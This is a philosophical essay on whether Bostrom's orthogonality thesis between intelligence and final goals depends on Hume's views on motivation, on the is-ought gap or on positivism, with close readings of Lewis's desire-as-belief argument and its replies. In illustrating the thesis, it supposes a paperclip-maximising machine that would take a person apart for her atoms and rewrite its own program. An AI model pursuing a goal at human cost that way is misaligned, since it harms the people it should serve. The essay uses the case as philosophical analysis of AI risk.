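# Is the orthogonality thesis positivist, Humean or neither?

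## What the orthogonality thesis says, and what is being asked about it

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about how an agent's intelligence relates to its final goals, meaning what it ultimately wants. Nick Bostrom named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He holds that "more or less any final goal" could in principle be combined with "more or less any level of intelligence". The name comes from geometry, where lines are orthogonal if they meet at right angles. Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, on which nearly every point stands for a possible agent.

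People who worry about advanced artificial intelligence care about the thesis because, if it is true, we can't infer that a machine will be kind from the fact that it is clever. The thesis also resembles older doctrines: David Hume's claim that reason alone never moves anyone to act, the logical positivists' claim that moral sentences state no facts, and the wider separation of facts from values that a group of German critics attacked in the 1960s under the name "positivism". These resemblances don't settle whether the thesis depends on any of these doctrines, and "depend" can mean several things that are easy to confuse.

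### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean instrumental rationality, which is skill at predicting, planning, and finding means to whatever ends an agent already has. This is narrower than wisdom or good sense. A burglar who watches a house for a week and picks the one night when the alarm is off is highly intelligent in this sense. Stuart Armstrong, who defends the thesis at greater length in *General Purpose Intelligence*, thinks "efficiency" would be a better word. His only criterion is whether an agent can achieve its goals across a wide range of situations.

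A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Most of what people pursue in a day is a means to something else. They catch the bus to get to work and work to earn money, and the chain eventually ends in a final goal, perhaps the happiness of their children.

The standard example of a strange final goal is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that wants nothing for its own sake except as many paperclips as possible. (*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) credits the example to a 2003 paper by Bostrom.) Such a machine might study physics, behave pleasantly and build factories, but only because each would lead to more paperclips.

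*Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference entry by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, argues that an agent could be both single-minded and clever. Suppose that aliens offered to pay humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. They would ask ordinary factual questions, such as how many paperclips a plan would yield and which plan would yield more. An agent that simply wanted paperclips could ask the same questions and get the same answers without being paid. The argument shows that these questions can be answered by reasoning, but it is less clear that an agent would reason equally well if a bare desire for paperclips replaced the human motive. Yudkowsky sees this gap and distinguishes a weak form of the thesis, that some agent can pursue the goal, from a strong form, that such an agent need not be twisted,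 inefficient or blind to anything. Someone can accept the weak form and reject the strong one if they think that a paperclip maximiser could keep going only by never noticing how pointless paperclips are.

Much depends on the thesis's narrow sense of "intelligence", as Bostrom acknowledges. He borrows a case from the moral philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who cares in the normal way about his future pains and pleasures, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit calls this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, since the man might still predict and plan superbly, which is all the thesis requires. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2022) object that the usual argument for danger from AI uses two notions of intelligence. The fear of losing control assumes machines with general intelligence, whereas the orthogonality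 thesis requires only instrumental intelligence, so the two claims cannot serve as premises of one argument. If Müller and Cannon are right, their objection undermines the argument for danger but not the thesis in Bostrom's sense of "intelligence". A richer definition would not remove the worry either because, as Yudkowsky points out, refusing to call a paperclip maximiser intelligent would not make it any less capable.

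### "In principle" and "more or less"

"In principle" marks the thesis as a claim about which agents are possible. Bostrom says in a footnote that nearly every pairing of goal and intelligence is logically possible, but that this does not make it easy to give a superintelligent machine a chosen goal. Yudkowsky says that for any workable goal, at least one possible agent pursues it intelligently. The thesis can therefore be true even if a particular design cannot take on a particular goal. Yudkowsky's own example is AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that can care only about its own sensory input, such as a reward signal. One could not easily make it want the world to contain large diamonds instead.

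The thesis therefore implies nothing about which agents are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that many readers take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", which would be a far stronger claim. If ninety-nine in every hundred clever machines that people ever build turned out to be benevolent, intelligence and benevolence would usually go together in practice, and the thesis would still be true. Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* discusses Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other, so that a system that became very good at one would tend to become good at the other. Dung notes that this is compatible with the thesis. If true, it would remove much of the reason for worrying about the thesis.

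The orthogonality thesis also doesn't imply anything about which goals are good. Someone who holds that a paperclip maximiser could exist need not think that maximising paperclips is a good goal.

The phrase "more or less" covers several exceptions. Bostrom mentions that a very dim system might lack the memory for very complicated goals, that an agent counts as having a goal only if the goal is properly connected to its decisions, and that a mind able to rewrite itself might not stay intelligent for long if it urgently wanted to be stupid. Armstrong says that the thesis, taken literally, is false, and he excludes two kinds of goal. Some refer to the agent's own intelligence, either directly ("I want to be much less efficient!") or indirectly, as when an agent wants to impress people who would like it to be less efficient. Others are too unwieldy for any agent to use, such as a goal that would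 take five planets' worth of material to write down, or one that the agent needs twenty years to consult. He defends the restricted thesis that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided that the goal is of feasible complexity and does not refer to the agent's intelligence.

Bostrom called the constraints "weak" in 2012 but dropped the word in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) argues that indefinitely large regions of the space of goals cannot go with indefinitely large regions of the space of intelligence, and that this defeats the thesis's basic point instead of merely blurring it. This is a fair criticism of the literal wording, and Armstrong had already conceded it. However many goals the exceptions exclude, though, none of them depends on whether a goal is worth having. They exclude goals for being too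 long or for being about the agent's own intelligence, and a short, silly goal like making paperclips is neither. If anything, the demand for simplicity would count more against human welfare, which is not simple to specify. The exceptions therefore don't help someone who hoped that intelligence would rule out bad goals *because they are bad*.

### Facts, values and motives

The fact-value distinction is the claim that statements about what is the case differ in kind from statements about what is good or ought to be done. "The window is shut" is a statement of fact, and "it would be good to have some air in here" is a statement of value. The philosopher of science Gerhard Schurz shows how the two combine in *Hypothetical value judgements*. If someone wants fresh air, a person who knows how to get it can tell her to open the window. The knowledge supplies the means, but the wish for air has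 to come from her. Schurz thinks scientists should advise the public in this conditional way, taking the basic values from the people they advise.

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone feels or decides. If a whole village enjoys setting fire to cats, a realist will say the village is mistaken, much as it might be mistaken about the distance to the sea. A realist can still accept the fact-value distinction, as long as she thinks moral truths are a special kind of truth.

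Universal moral internalism is the further claim that any mind that fully grasps a moral truth must be moved by it. On this view, a man who finds a wallet in the street and fully understands that he ought to return it must feel at least some pull towards returning it, and so must a Martian or a machine with the same understanding. Yudkowsky, who found no standard term for the position, calls it "universalist moral internalism" and thinks it outright contradicts the orthogonality thesis. Philosophers who call themselves internalists usually hold a more modest view. Dung describes a common version on which moral judgement motivates only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or who meet some other condition. A paperclip maximiser might well fail to meet such a condition.

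These terms matter because together they yield an argument against the thesis, which Dung takes from Olle Häggström. It holds that there are objective moral truths, that a superintelligence would know them because they are knowable, and that anyone who judges that they ought to do something has some motive to do it, so a superintelligence would be moved to act morally. Philosophers take these premises seriously. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism and about 41 per cent towards internalism, though the survey did not ask about the universal kind. *Against Coercion* (2026) comes close to the universal kind when it argues that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, the AI will align itself with the objective values whatever its designers want. But if an agent that knows what is right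 and ignores it does not count as a "genuine" moral agent, such an agent is no counterexample to this claim, and a paperclip maximiser remains possible.

A theory of what moral sentences mean is different from a theory of what moves agents to act. Emotivism is a theory of meaning. It holds that someone who says "stealing is wrong" expresses disapproval, as he might by booing, and states nothing that could be true or false. The Humean theory of motivation holds that belief alone never moves anyone and that a separate desire is always needed. On this view, a man who believes stealing is wrong still needs some desire, such as a desire to be honest, to move him to hand back a wallet. Internalism can look like a theory of motivation and turn out to be partly a theory of what moral sentences mean. Dung argues that internalists accept that a professor of ethics could lecture brilliantly on duty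 without caring about it, but deny that she would be making real moral judgements.

### Where the word "positivist" comes from

In October 1961 the German Sociological Association met at Tübingen to discuss the logic of the social sciences. Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, presented twenty-seven theses, and Theodor Adorno replied for the Frankfurt School, a circle of social critics who drew on Hegel and Marx. Jürgen Habermas took up Adorno's side in 1963, and Hans Albert answered for Popper's. *The Positivist Dispute in German Sociology* (Adorno, Albert and colleagues, 1976) contains the main texts in English. Habermas used "positivists" for thinkers who separated facts from decisions, and so held that science could discover which means lead to which ends but could not check the ends themselves. Nobody in the dispute, including Popper, accepted the label. *The Positivism Dispute in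 German Sociology, 1954–1970* instead traces the dispute to quarrels among German sociologists in the mid-1950s and gives Popper a smaller part.

The orthogonality thesis seems to continue the separation of means from ends that these critics disliked. Adorno complained at Tübingen of an age in which means and ends are "split asunder", with the means growing ever more rational and the ends ever less so. A paperclip maximiser, which pursues a pointless goal with great intelligence, fits that description. Present-day critics describe the thesis in similar terms. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), it assumes "an absolute separation" between intelligence and values, whereas the intelligence of evolved creatures involves values from the start, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs. That may well be true of organisms, but it is evidence against the thesis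 only if every possible mind must resemble an evolved one in this respect.

The fact-value distinction also concerns statements, whereas the orthogonality thesis concerns agents. Yudkowsky comes closest to connecting them when he describes a paperclip maximiser as a machine made entirely out of questions of fact. It works out how many paperclips each action would produce and takes the action that produces the most, without considering what it ought to do. He says this requires only a weak version of Hume's point about "is" and "ought", namely that one can settle some plain questions of fact without first settling any question of value.

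### Four ways of depending on a doctrine

Suppose a man says that an old footbridge will bear a horse. If he is right, it will also bear a dog, so his claim *entails* this. His claim *presupposes* that the footbridge exists, because otherwise neither the claim nor its denial would be about anything. If a neighbour says she rode a horse across last week, her report *supports* the claim, but the bridge could bear a horse even if she made the story up. If the man got the claim from his grandmother, who believed that a saint looks after the bridge, the claim *descends from* her belief in the saint, but the bridge could bear a horse even if there were no saint.

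The orthogonality thesis can be related to a philosophical doctrine in four ways. It entails the doctrine if accepting the thesis and rejecting the doctrine would be a contradiction. It presupposes the doctrine if nobody can state the thesis or argue about it without first assuming the doctrine. A true claim entails whatever it presupposes, but it can also entail things it does not presuppose. A doctrine supports the thesis if its truth would make the thesis more credible, perhaps only by removing an objection. Whether the thesis descends from a doctrine is a historical question about who read whom and what they took from it.

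Writers on the thesis already use some of these words carefully. Dung says that the thesis presupposes an instrumental understanding of intelligence and entails that a superintelligence could have bad goals. Bostrom says that the Humean theory of motivation can support the thesis, but that the thesis does not presuppose it. Claims about ancestry are the ones most often mistaken for claims of another kind. Even if citations led from Bostrom back to Hume, they would not show that refuting Hume refutes Bostrom. A lack of citations would not show that the two views are independent either, because people can rely on the same premise without having read each other.

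## Hume on motivation, reason and morality

Writers on AI cite David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, for different claims. "Humean" can refer to at least three, all from *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). The first is that belief alone never moves us to act. The second is that reason serves our passions, Hume's word for desires and emotions, and cannot condemn what we ultimately want. The third, known as the is-ought gap, is that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises only about what is. A person can accept one of these claims and reject another, so anyone who calls the orthogonality thesis Humean has to say which claim they mean.

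### Belief and action

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume argues that reason alone cannot motivate action, and so cannot oppose passion. He is rejecting the common view that the two compete for control of a person, and that a good person is one whose reason wins. Some reasoning is about relations between ideas, as in mathematics. A merchant adds up his accounts with a customer only because he wants to know what sum will settle the debt. Other reasoning is about causes and effects. We use it to learn that fire burns and that coats keep out the cold, but this is useful only to someone who already minds being burnt or cold. If we cared about neither a cause nor its effect, Hume says, it would not concern us in the least to learn that one produces the other.

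Hume infers that reason cannot hold a passion back either, because only a contrary impulse can do that and reason cannot produce one. If an angry man lowers his fist, some other passion must have stopped him, perhaps fear of prison or affection for the person in front of him. Hume thinks people often credit reason in such cases because some passions, such as kindness to children and the love of life, cause so little commotion in the mind that they are mistaken for reason. He takes strength of mind to be the habit of letting these calm passions prevail over violent ones.

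### What reason can criticise

The best-known sentence in the *Treatise* is that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". Hume supports it with an argument about truth. The belief that a window is shut can be false, because it represents the window as being a certain way. A passion, he thinks, represents nothing. Being angry is like being thirsty or being more than five foot high: it is a condition a person is in, and there is nothing for it to be wrong about. (The comparison is an odd one, since people are usually angry *at* someone, and nobody is five foot high at anyone.)

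So we can call a passion unreasonable only when a false belief comes with it. A woman may be afraid of a burglar who turns out to be the cat. A man who wants to catch a train may run to the wrong platform. Hume's own example is a fruit that he wants because he thinks it delicious, and stops wanting once someone convinces him that it tastes bad. Where there is no such mistake, the understanding "can neither justify nor condemn" the passion. Hume says that he would not be going against reason if he preferred the end of the whole world to a scratch on his finger, chose his own ruin to spare a stranger some slight unease, or even preferred what he admitted was the lesser good for himself. By the same argument, we couldn't call a paperclip maximiser unreasonable if it knew exactly what it was doing.

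Scholars disagree about whether Hume meant this as a theory of rationality. On one reading, he held that a rational person takes effective means to her ends, whatever they are, which is what people usually mean by a "Humean" account of rationality. On another, he had no theory of rational action, because he thought that neither actions nor desires can be rational or irrational. Much in the text supports the second reading. At the end of the paragraph about the scratched finger, Hume says that even when a passion rests on a false judgment, strictly speaking the judgment is unreasonable, not the passion. Later in the *Treatise* he says that actions can be laudable or blameable but "cannot be reasonable or unreasonable".

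The dispute matters less to the orthogonality thesis than one might expect. Hume would count most of what Bostrom calls "intelligence" as making true judgments about causes and effects, which reason can do well or badly on either reading. If Hume had no theory of rational action, he is not the source of the idea that a *rational* agent pursues its goals efficiently. But Bostrom's claim is about what a skilful agent might want, and it doesn't depend on that idea coming from Hume.

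### From facts to duties

Later in the *Treatise*, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, Hume argues that moral rules are not conclusions of reason. Morality affects what people do, since they sometimes hold back from an act because they think it unjust. Hume has already argued that reason alone never has such an effect, so he concludes that morality must come from something else. The argument uses his claim about motivation, but it also needs the premise that moral opinions move people, which he takes from common experience. Someone who thinks that people can sincerely judge an act wrong and not care at all could reject the argument without disputing his claim about motivation.

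Hume also describes an acorn that falls from an oak and grows into a sapling, which eventually overtops its parent and kills it. The sapling stands in the same relation to the oak as a murderous child to its father, yet nobody blames the sapling. Hume thinks that if vice were a relation we could detect by reason, we would detect it here too. He then asks the reader to examine a wilful murder from every side. The reader will find motives, thoughts and actions, but will not find the vice until he looks at his own feelings and notices that he disapproves.

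Hume raises the is-ought gap at the very end, almost as an afterthought. He notices that moral writers spend some time saying what is and is not the case, then suddenly begin to say what ought and ought not to be. He asks them to explain how the new kind of statement could follow from the old. Suppose a river is rising and a family is asleep beside it. We can't conclude that someone ought to wake them unless we add that it would be bad for them to drown. We rarely state that premise because nobody disagrees with it.

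A philosopher can accept the is-ought gap and reject Hume's claim about motivation. She might hold that nobody can deduce moral truths from ordinary facts, that we know them by a special kind of insight, and that whoever has the insight feels moved. Another philosopher might reject the gap because he defines "good" as "pleasant" and so can deduce what is good from facts about pleasure. He can still agree with Hume about motivation if he thinks people pursue the good only when they happen to want it. It is also possible to accept the claim about motivation and reject the claim about ends. Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays needs some desire in order to act, as everyone does according to Hume, but Parfit thinks reason can condemn the pattern of desires he has.

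A less famous passage comes closest to the orthogonality thesis. Hume's opponents believed that right and wrong are eternal relations, the same for every rational creature and binding even on God. Hume replies that it is "one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it". Even if these relations existed, his opponents would still have to prove that perceiving them moves the will in every well-disposed mind, however immensely those minds differ. He thinks nobody can prove this in advance, because we learn what causes what only from experience.

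This is an objection to universal moral internalism, made about 270 years before Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, but it is more cautious than that thesis. Hume says that nobody can prove that every mind would respond to moral truth. According to the orthogonality thesis, some possible minds of great intelligence would pursue other things, which doesn't follow from the lack of a proof that every mind would respond to moral truth.

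### Two modern defences of the theory of motivation

When Bostrom compares his thesis with Hume's views, he means the claim about motivation. In a footnote he cites three quite different modern defences of that claim, by Michael Smith (1987), David Lewis (1988) and Neil Sinhababu (2009).

Smith's argument uses the idea of direction of fit. A map is supposed to match the town, so if it leaves out a street, we correct the map. An architect's plan works in the other direction. If the house lacks a wall that the plan includes, the builder adds the wall. Smith thinks that beliefs are like maps and desires are like plans. If I believe there is milk in the fridge and then see an empty shelf, my belief tends to disappear. If I want there to be milk in the fridge, I still want it after seeing the empty shelf, and I may go to the shop. Being moved to act means having a goal, and having a goal means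 being in a state that the world is supposed to fit. Smith counts any such state as a desire, so he concludes that nobody acts without a desire.

An opponent can reply that one state might be both a map and a plan. For example, a woman's conviction that she ought to visit her mother might both represent what is right and direct what she does. Smith's argument also counts as a "desire" anything that plays the part of a plan, and it doesn't establish where desires come from. A person might need a desire in order to act and still acquire that desire by thinking about what is right.

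In *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, Sinhababu makes two claims about desire. The first is that action requires a desire, and requires no other mental state except a belief about how to get what one desires. The second is that reasoning can give someone a new desire as its conclusion only if a desire was among its premises. For example, a man who wants to stay healthy and learns that walking is good for him may come to want a walk. If he had no desires, he could not reason his way from the same fact to wanting one.

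The second part matters more for AI. If only the first part were true, a paperclip maximiser would still need a desire before it could do anything kind, but it might reason from the mere belief that suffering is bad to a desire to prevent suffering. If both parts are true, it cannot do this, because the only desire it can reason from is its desire for paperclips. Sinhababu's restriction applies only to reasoning, so a designer or a fault could still change the machine's goals.

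### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

In *Desire as Belief* (1988), David Lewis defends the claim that desire alone moves us. He considers an opponent's counterexample, in which a department has to choose between two candidates, Meane and Neiss. One member would much rather have Neiss as a colleague, but she votes for Meane because she believes that hiring Meane would be good. She seems to have acted on her belief and against her desires. Lewis replies that she was moved by a desire to do what is good. He calls this desire cold, in contrast to her warm liking for Neiss.

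The opponent may answer that if the cold desire comes automatically with the belief, then Hume has lost in all but name. Lewis therefore turns this suggestion into a precise thesis that he can test. Let A be the proposition that the department hires Meane, and let G be the proposition that it would be good if it did. A person's credence in a proposition is how strongly she believes it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Put her desires on the same scale. The desire-as-belief thesis is that a rational person's desire for A always equals her credence in G:

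desire for A = credence in G

Lewis thinks this is impossible except in trivial cases. He later called his 1988 proof "needlessly complicated" and gave a shorter one in a 1996 sequel (Hájek and Pettit 2004, *Desire Beyond Belief*). *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (Campbell 2017) sets out the shorter proof most clearly.

The proof also needs the premise that merely learning that A is true doesn't change how much someone wants A. This comes from how decision theory, the mathematical theory of rational choice, values an uncertain prospect. For example, how much a person wants a picnic is an average of how much she wants one in the sun and how much she wants one in the rain, weighted by how likely she thinks each kind of weather is *if there is a picnic*. Learning that the picnic is definitely on doesn't change those weights, so the average stays the same.

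Now put the two premises together. Before the vote, the member's desire for A equals her credence in G. After she learns that A is true, her desire for A must equal her new credence in G, which is her old credence in G given A. But learning A was not supposed to change the desire. So the two credences must be equal:

credence in G given A = credence in G

In other words, A and G must be probabilistically independent. Learning whether the department hires Meane must not change her credence that hiring him would be good. A and G may be independent at first, but they don't stay that way. Suppose they are independent and her credence in each is 0.5, so she gives each of the four combinations a credence of 0.25. A well-informed friend then tells her that at least one of A and G is true. This rules out the combination in which both are false, and she divides its 0.25 equally among the other three.

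| Combination | Credence before | Credence after learning "A or G" |
|---|---|---|
| Meane gets the job, and that is good | 0.25 | 0.333 |
| Meane gets the job, and that is not good | 0.25 | 0.333 |
| Meane does not get the job, but it would have been good | 0.25 | 0.333 |
| Meane does not get the job, and it would not have been good | 0.25 | 0 |

Her credence in G is now 0.667, the sum of the first and third rows. Her credence in G given A is still 0.5, because the two combinations in which Meane gets the job remain equally likely. By the desire-as-belief thesis, she now wants Meane to get the job to degree 0.667, but will want it only to degree 0.5 once she hears that he has got it. Yet we assumed that hearing the news would not change her desire. We must therefore reject one of the premises or deny that she should revise her credences in the ordinary way. Lewis rejects desire as belief.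 Hájek and Pettit add that it doesn't help to say that desire is only nearly equal to the credence, or proportional to it, because examples like this one can make the two differ widely.

Campbell quotes Graham Oddie, who called the result "a massive problem for realism about value". If beliefs about what is good can't bring desires with them, it is hard to see how there could be truths about goodness that guide anyone who knows them.

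### What the replies leave standing

Campbell describes a reply by Huw Price, who changes the equation so that a rational person's desire for A equals her credence in G *given A*. The department member then wants Meane hired to degree 0.5 before her friend speaks, after her friend speaks and after the appointment, and the contradiction disappears. Lewis answers that Price's view is really the view that there is a single objective good, the same for everyone, and that a rational agent wants anything to the degree that she expects it to bring this good about. Lewis calls this anti-Humean, "but not the right form of anti-Humeanism". He was arguing against opponents who allow that two rational people with the same evidence might want different things.

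The view that all rational agents pursue one objective good threatens the orthogonality thesis much more than the view Lewis refuted, because it leaves no room for a rational paperclip maximiser unless paperclips happen to be the objective good. Campbell says that Lewis did not try to refute it, presumably because he thought it had no real chance of being true. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, argues that both Humeans and their opponents should accept a similar view, that a rational person desires things in proportion to their *expected* goodness, and that this is consistent with decision theory. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, treated the view Lewis left unrefuted and Broome's view as one thesis and showed that it can hold together with three further conditions only in trivial cases. He considers the conditions reasonable,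 but a defender can still reject one of them.

Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's mathematics but question his assumption that G is the same proposition before and after the friend speaks. If "it would be good to hire Meane" just means "I approve of hiring Meane", the sentence states a different fact once the department member's state of mind changes, and the proof fails. Lewis had foreseen this reply and thought it too easy, since for almost any state of mind one can find *some* proposition whose credence happens to match the desire. Hájek and Pettit respond that established ethical theories interpret "good" in this way for reasons unrelated to Lewis's proof.

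The loophole allows some views that threaten the orthogonality thesis and some that don't. If "good" means "what I approve of", the thesis is safe, because a paperclip maximiser approves of paperclips and so can desire exactly what it believes good. Hájek and Pettit also have a less subjective version, in which goodness is the same for everyone and the right act is the one that promises the most goodness *by the agent's own estimate of the probabilities*. An agent that had to desire whatever it believed right in this sense would be aiming at the common good, however mistaken its estimates.

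A more technical objection is that Lewis's picture of the credences begs the question. Let H be the proposition that something good happens. A rational person is certain that it would be good if something good happened, so desire as belief implies that she gives H the highest possible value and its negation the lowest. From this and the averaging rule, Campbell derives that her desire for A equals her credence in H given A. Desire as belief already made that desire equal to her credence in G, so her credence in G must equal her credence in H given A. Learning A doesn't change that conditional credence, so it can't change her credence in G either, and nobody who believes in desire as belief should have accepted the four-way table. Campbell admits that Lewis could appeal to his earlier work, which purports to prove that no proposition's credence can match a conditional credence in this way.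 But that would be a new argument, and philosophers dispute the earlier work too.

In *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Bradley and List (2009) question the friend's news. "Either Meane gets the job or it would be good if he did" is a peculiar thing to learn, because it mixes a plain fact with a value. Bradley and List describe each possible world as a pair consisting of all the plain facts and all the truths about what is good, and they let a person's credences about the two be independent. If she then learns only plain facts, her opinions about what is good do not change, and the equation always holds for plain propositions whose goodness is purely a matter of value. If she learns something mixed, they see no reason to insist that her desires stay fixed. Their example is a decathlete who is poor at sprinting but good at the high jump, and so would like the standards of athletic excellence to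 favour jumpers. If he learned that he would do well in the sprint after all, he might prefer standards that favour sprinters.

This reply shows that one can reject one Humean claim while relying on something close to another. Bradley and List defend a theory that contradicts Hume on motivation by keeping facts and values apart, a distinction closely related to Hume's point about "is" and "ought". In *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) go further and say that Humeans and anti-Humeans might both want some version of desire as belief to be true.

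Lewis seems to have refuted one exact equation between desire and belief, under assumptions that its supporters have ways to reject. He has not shown that believing something good can never bring with it a desire for it. A defender of the orthogonality thesis would need more than Lewis's argument, because he chose not to argue against the view that most threatens the thesis.

### Which Hume the writers on AI use

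Bostrom uses the claim about motivation to answer an objection. The objection is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would acquire certain beliefs, perhaps about what is good, and that these beliefs would necessarily give it certain motives. If Hume is right that belief and motive are separate, the beliefs would not necessarily give it those motives. The claim has to be fairly strong to answer the objection, because an objector could accept that every action needs a desire and still say that the right beliefs would *produce* the desire. Bostrom therefore needs something like the second part of Sinhababu's theory. But he uses Hume's view only as support, and he gives three ways in which the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume were wrong.

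Armstrong compares the thesis with a different part of the *Treatise*, calling it analogous to Hume's thesis about "the independence of reason and morality" but saying that it applies more narrowly. Armstrong uses "intelligence", meaning only efficiency, in place of "reason", which may include good sense about what to pursue. He also replaces "morality" with "final goals", which an agent can have without any moral opinions. The analogy is loose, because Hume was asking how we tell right from wrong, while Armstrong is asking what kinds of agent could exist. It fits best with Hume's remark that knowing virtue is one thing and conforming the will to it another.

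Armstrong also has arguments that don't depend on the analogy. He deliberately sets aside the debate over moral realism because he regards his question as mainly an empirical one about which motivations people could program into a machine. In one of these arguments, he imagines an "oracle", a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. If the oracle were attached to a machine of human ability with an odd goal, the machine could ask it about each possible action and choose the one that best served that goal. Together they would amount to a superintelligence with that goal. Anyone who denies the thesis therefore has to say that nobody could build such an oracle. None of this depends on whether beliefs can motivate human beings.

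Neither Bostrom nor Armstrong rests the orthogonality thesis on the Humean theory of motivation, though both are often said to. Bostrom says outright that the thesis doesn't presuppose the theory. Armstrong mentions the theory only to report that Bostrom's version doesn't depend on it, and his own comparison is with Hume's claim about reason and morality.

Soon after stating Bostrom's thesis in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) draw on Hume's claim about ends, citing him for the view that reason is the slave of passion and that nobody can rationally derive a passion. They restate this as the view that an artificial general intelligence, a machine at least as capable as people across a wide range of tasks, will use its intelligence to achieve its goals and will not conclude that they are pointless. This is a prediction about what such machines will do, whereas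 Bostrom's thesis is about which agents are possible. Hume's claim doesn't quite imply this prediction either. If reason cannot condemn a final goal, then no machine will reason its way out of one, but it might still lose the goal in some other way. Hume himself thought that people's passions vary with their temper.

Yudkowsky starts from the is-ought gap. He treats words like "ought" and "better" as signs of a ranking, so someone who says it is better to go outside than to stay in ranks going out above staying in. Hume doubted that anyone could derive such a ranking from facts alone. Yudkowsky sets that question aside because he needs only "a much weaker version" of Hume's point, namely that we can find out whether it is sunny without first deciding whether we ought to go out. Discovering that the is-ought gap is false would therefore not weaken the orthogonality thesis. Even if someone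 proved that the duties of parents follow from the facts of human biology, other people could still check the weather without knowing the proof. Philosophers who deny that facts and values separate cleanly, such as Hilary Putnam, might object even to the weaker version, but it is hard to dispute for a question like "how many paperclips are in this box?"

Yudkowsky says there are two ways to connect this with a paperclip maximiser. The simpler way is to think of the machine as having its own ranking, "makes more paperclips", which plays the role in its reasoning that "better" plays in ours. It can be excellent at physics because questions of physics don't depend on either ranking. When it takes a person apart for her atoms, it is applying its own ranking, not judging that she is worth little on ours. The trouble is that the original argument can then start again, since one can ask whether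 a very clever machine would notice that our ranking is better *justified* than its own. One can reply that "justified" belongs to yet another ranking that the machine doesn't use, but by now we are imagining the machine as a stubborn opponent in a debate about ethics.

Yudkowsky therefore prefers to think of the machine as dealing only with questions of fact. Even if it rewrites its own program, it calculates only how many paperclips the new program would lead to, not whether the new program is justified. It has no opinion about the value of human life, so it doesn't disagree with us about it. Watching it could teach us a lot about manufacturing but nothing about ethics. Its existence would therefore be no evidence that all values are equally arbitrary, and a moral realist can consistently accept that such a machine is possible.

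One might object that Yudkowsky has left something out, since a machine that only worked out the best action would be an oracle and would make no paperclips. The paperclip maximiser also needs a rule that makes it take the action with the highest count. A Humean will call this rule the machine's desire, and will say that Yudkowsky has moved the desire from the questions into the machine's design. Someone who rejects Hume's claim about motivation could say instead that a factual belief moves this machine to act. The machine behaves the same way under both descriptions, so Yudkowsky's argument requires neither.

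| Author | Humean claim | What the author does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Motivation: belief alone never moves us to act | Uses it to answer an objection, and says the thesis does not presuppose it |
| Armstrong | Reason and morality are independent | Draws an analogy with narrower terms, and argues for the thesis on other grounds |
| Everitt and colleagues | Ends: reason serves the passions and cannot derive them | Cite it beside the thesis, and restate it as a prediction about machines |
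| Yudkowsky | The is-ought gap | Needs only a weaker version: we can settle some facts without settling any values |

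## Whether the thesis needs Hume's theory of motivation

Bostrom says that the orthogonality thesis "does not presuppose" the Humean theory of motivation. He means that the thesis could be true even if the theory were false, not just that people who reject the theory can still state the thesis and argue about it.

Hume's theory of motivation covers every agent and every belief, so a single belief that moved a single person without help from a desire would refute it. If a woman came to believe that she ought to apologise to her brother, and that belief alone moved her to phone him, Hume's theory would be false, but nothing would follow about what a superintelligent machine must want. An opponent of the orthogonality thesis has to show that the right beliefs would move *every* sufficiently intelligent mind, and would move it so strongly that it could not go on making paperclips.

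*Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a blog essay, describes the "motivating belief objection", which claims that great intelligence would bring motivating beliefs with it. Bostrom gives three ways the objection could fail even if Hume were wrong. The agent might have a desire strong enough to override the beliefs, it might be highly intelligent without ever acquiring them, or it might have nothing resembling a belief or desire. He needs only one of these to be possible.

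### An overriding desire

Bostrom says that an agent of any intelligence could pursue any course of action if it had a strong enough standing desire to do so, even if some of its beliefs motivated it to do otherwise. Similarly, a man may sincerely believe that he ought to visit his aunt in hospital, and the belief may give him some motivation to go, but he stays at home because he has a stronger desire to watch the cup final. We wouldn't conclude that he is bad at planning.

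Many of Hume's opponents leave room for an agent that makes a moral judgement and acts against it. *Moral Motivation*, an essay against Hume, claims that reason can produce moral judgements that motivate people independently of their desires, and that this helps to explain weakness of will. But weak-willed people act against their moral judgements. Even internalism, as *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines it, guarantees only "at least a minimal motivation" to act on a sincere moral judgement. A minimal motivation to spare humanity would not stop a machine that had a much stronger desire to make paperclips.

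*Against Coercion* claims that a genuine moral agent would align itself with objective values. It also observes that people can break moral laws, unlike physical ones, and that praise and blame make sense only because of this. These claims are in tension, because if a moral agent can break a moral law it knows about, then knowing the objective values does not guarantee that it will follow them.

To rule out an overriding desire, an opponent has to say that moral beliefs always outweigh desires. According to *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)*, a staunch moral realist would probably say roughly this. The claim is harder to find in the work of the philosophers who have argued most carefully against Hume.

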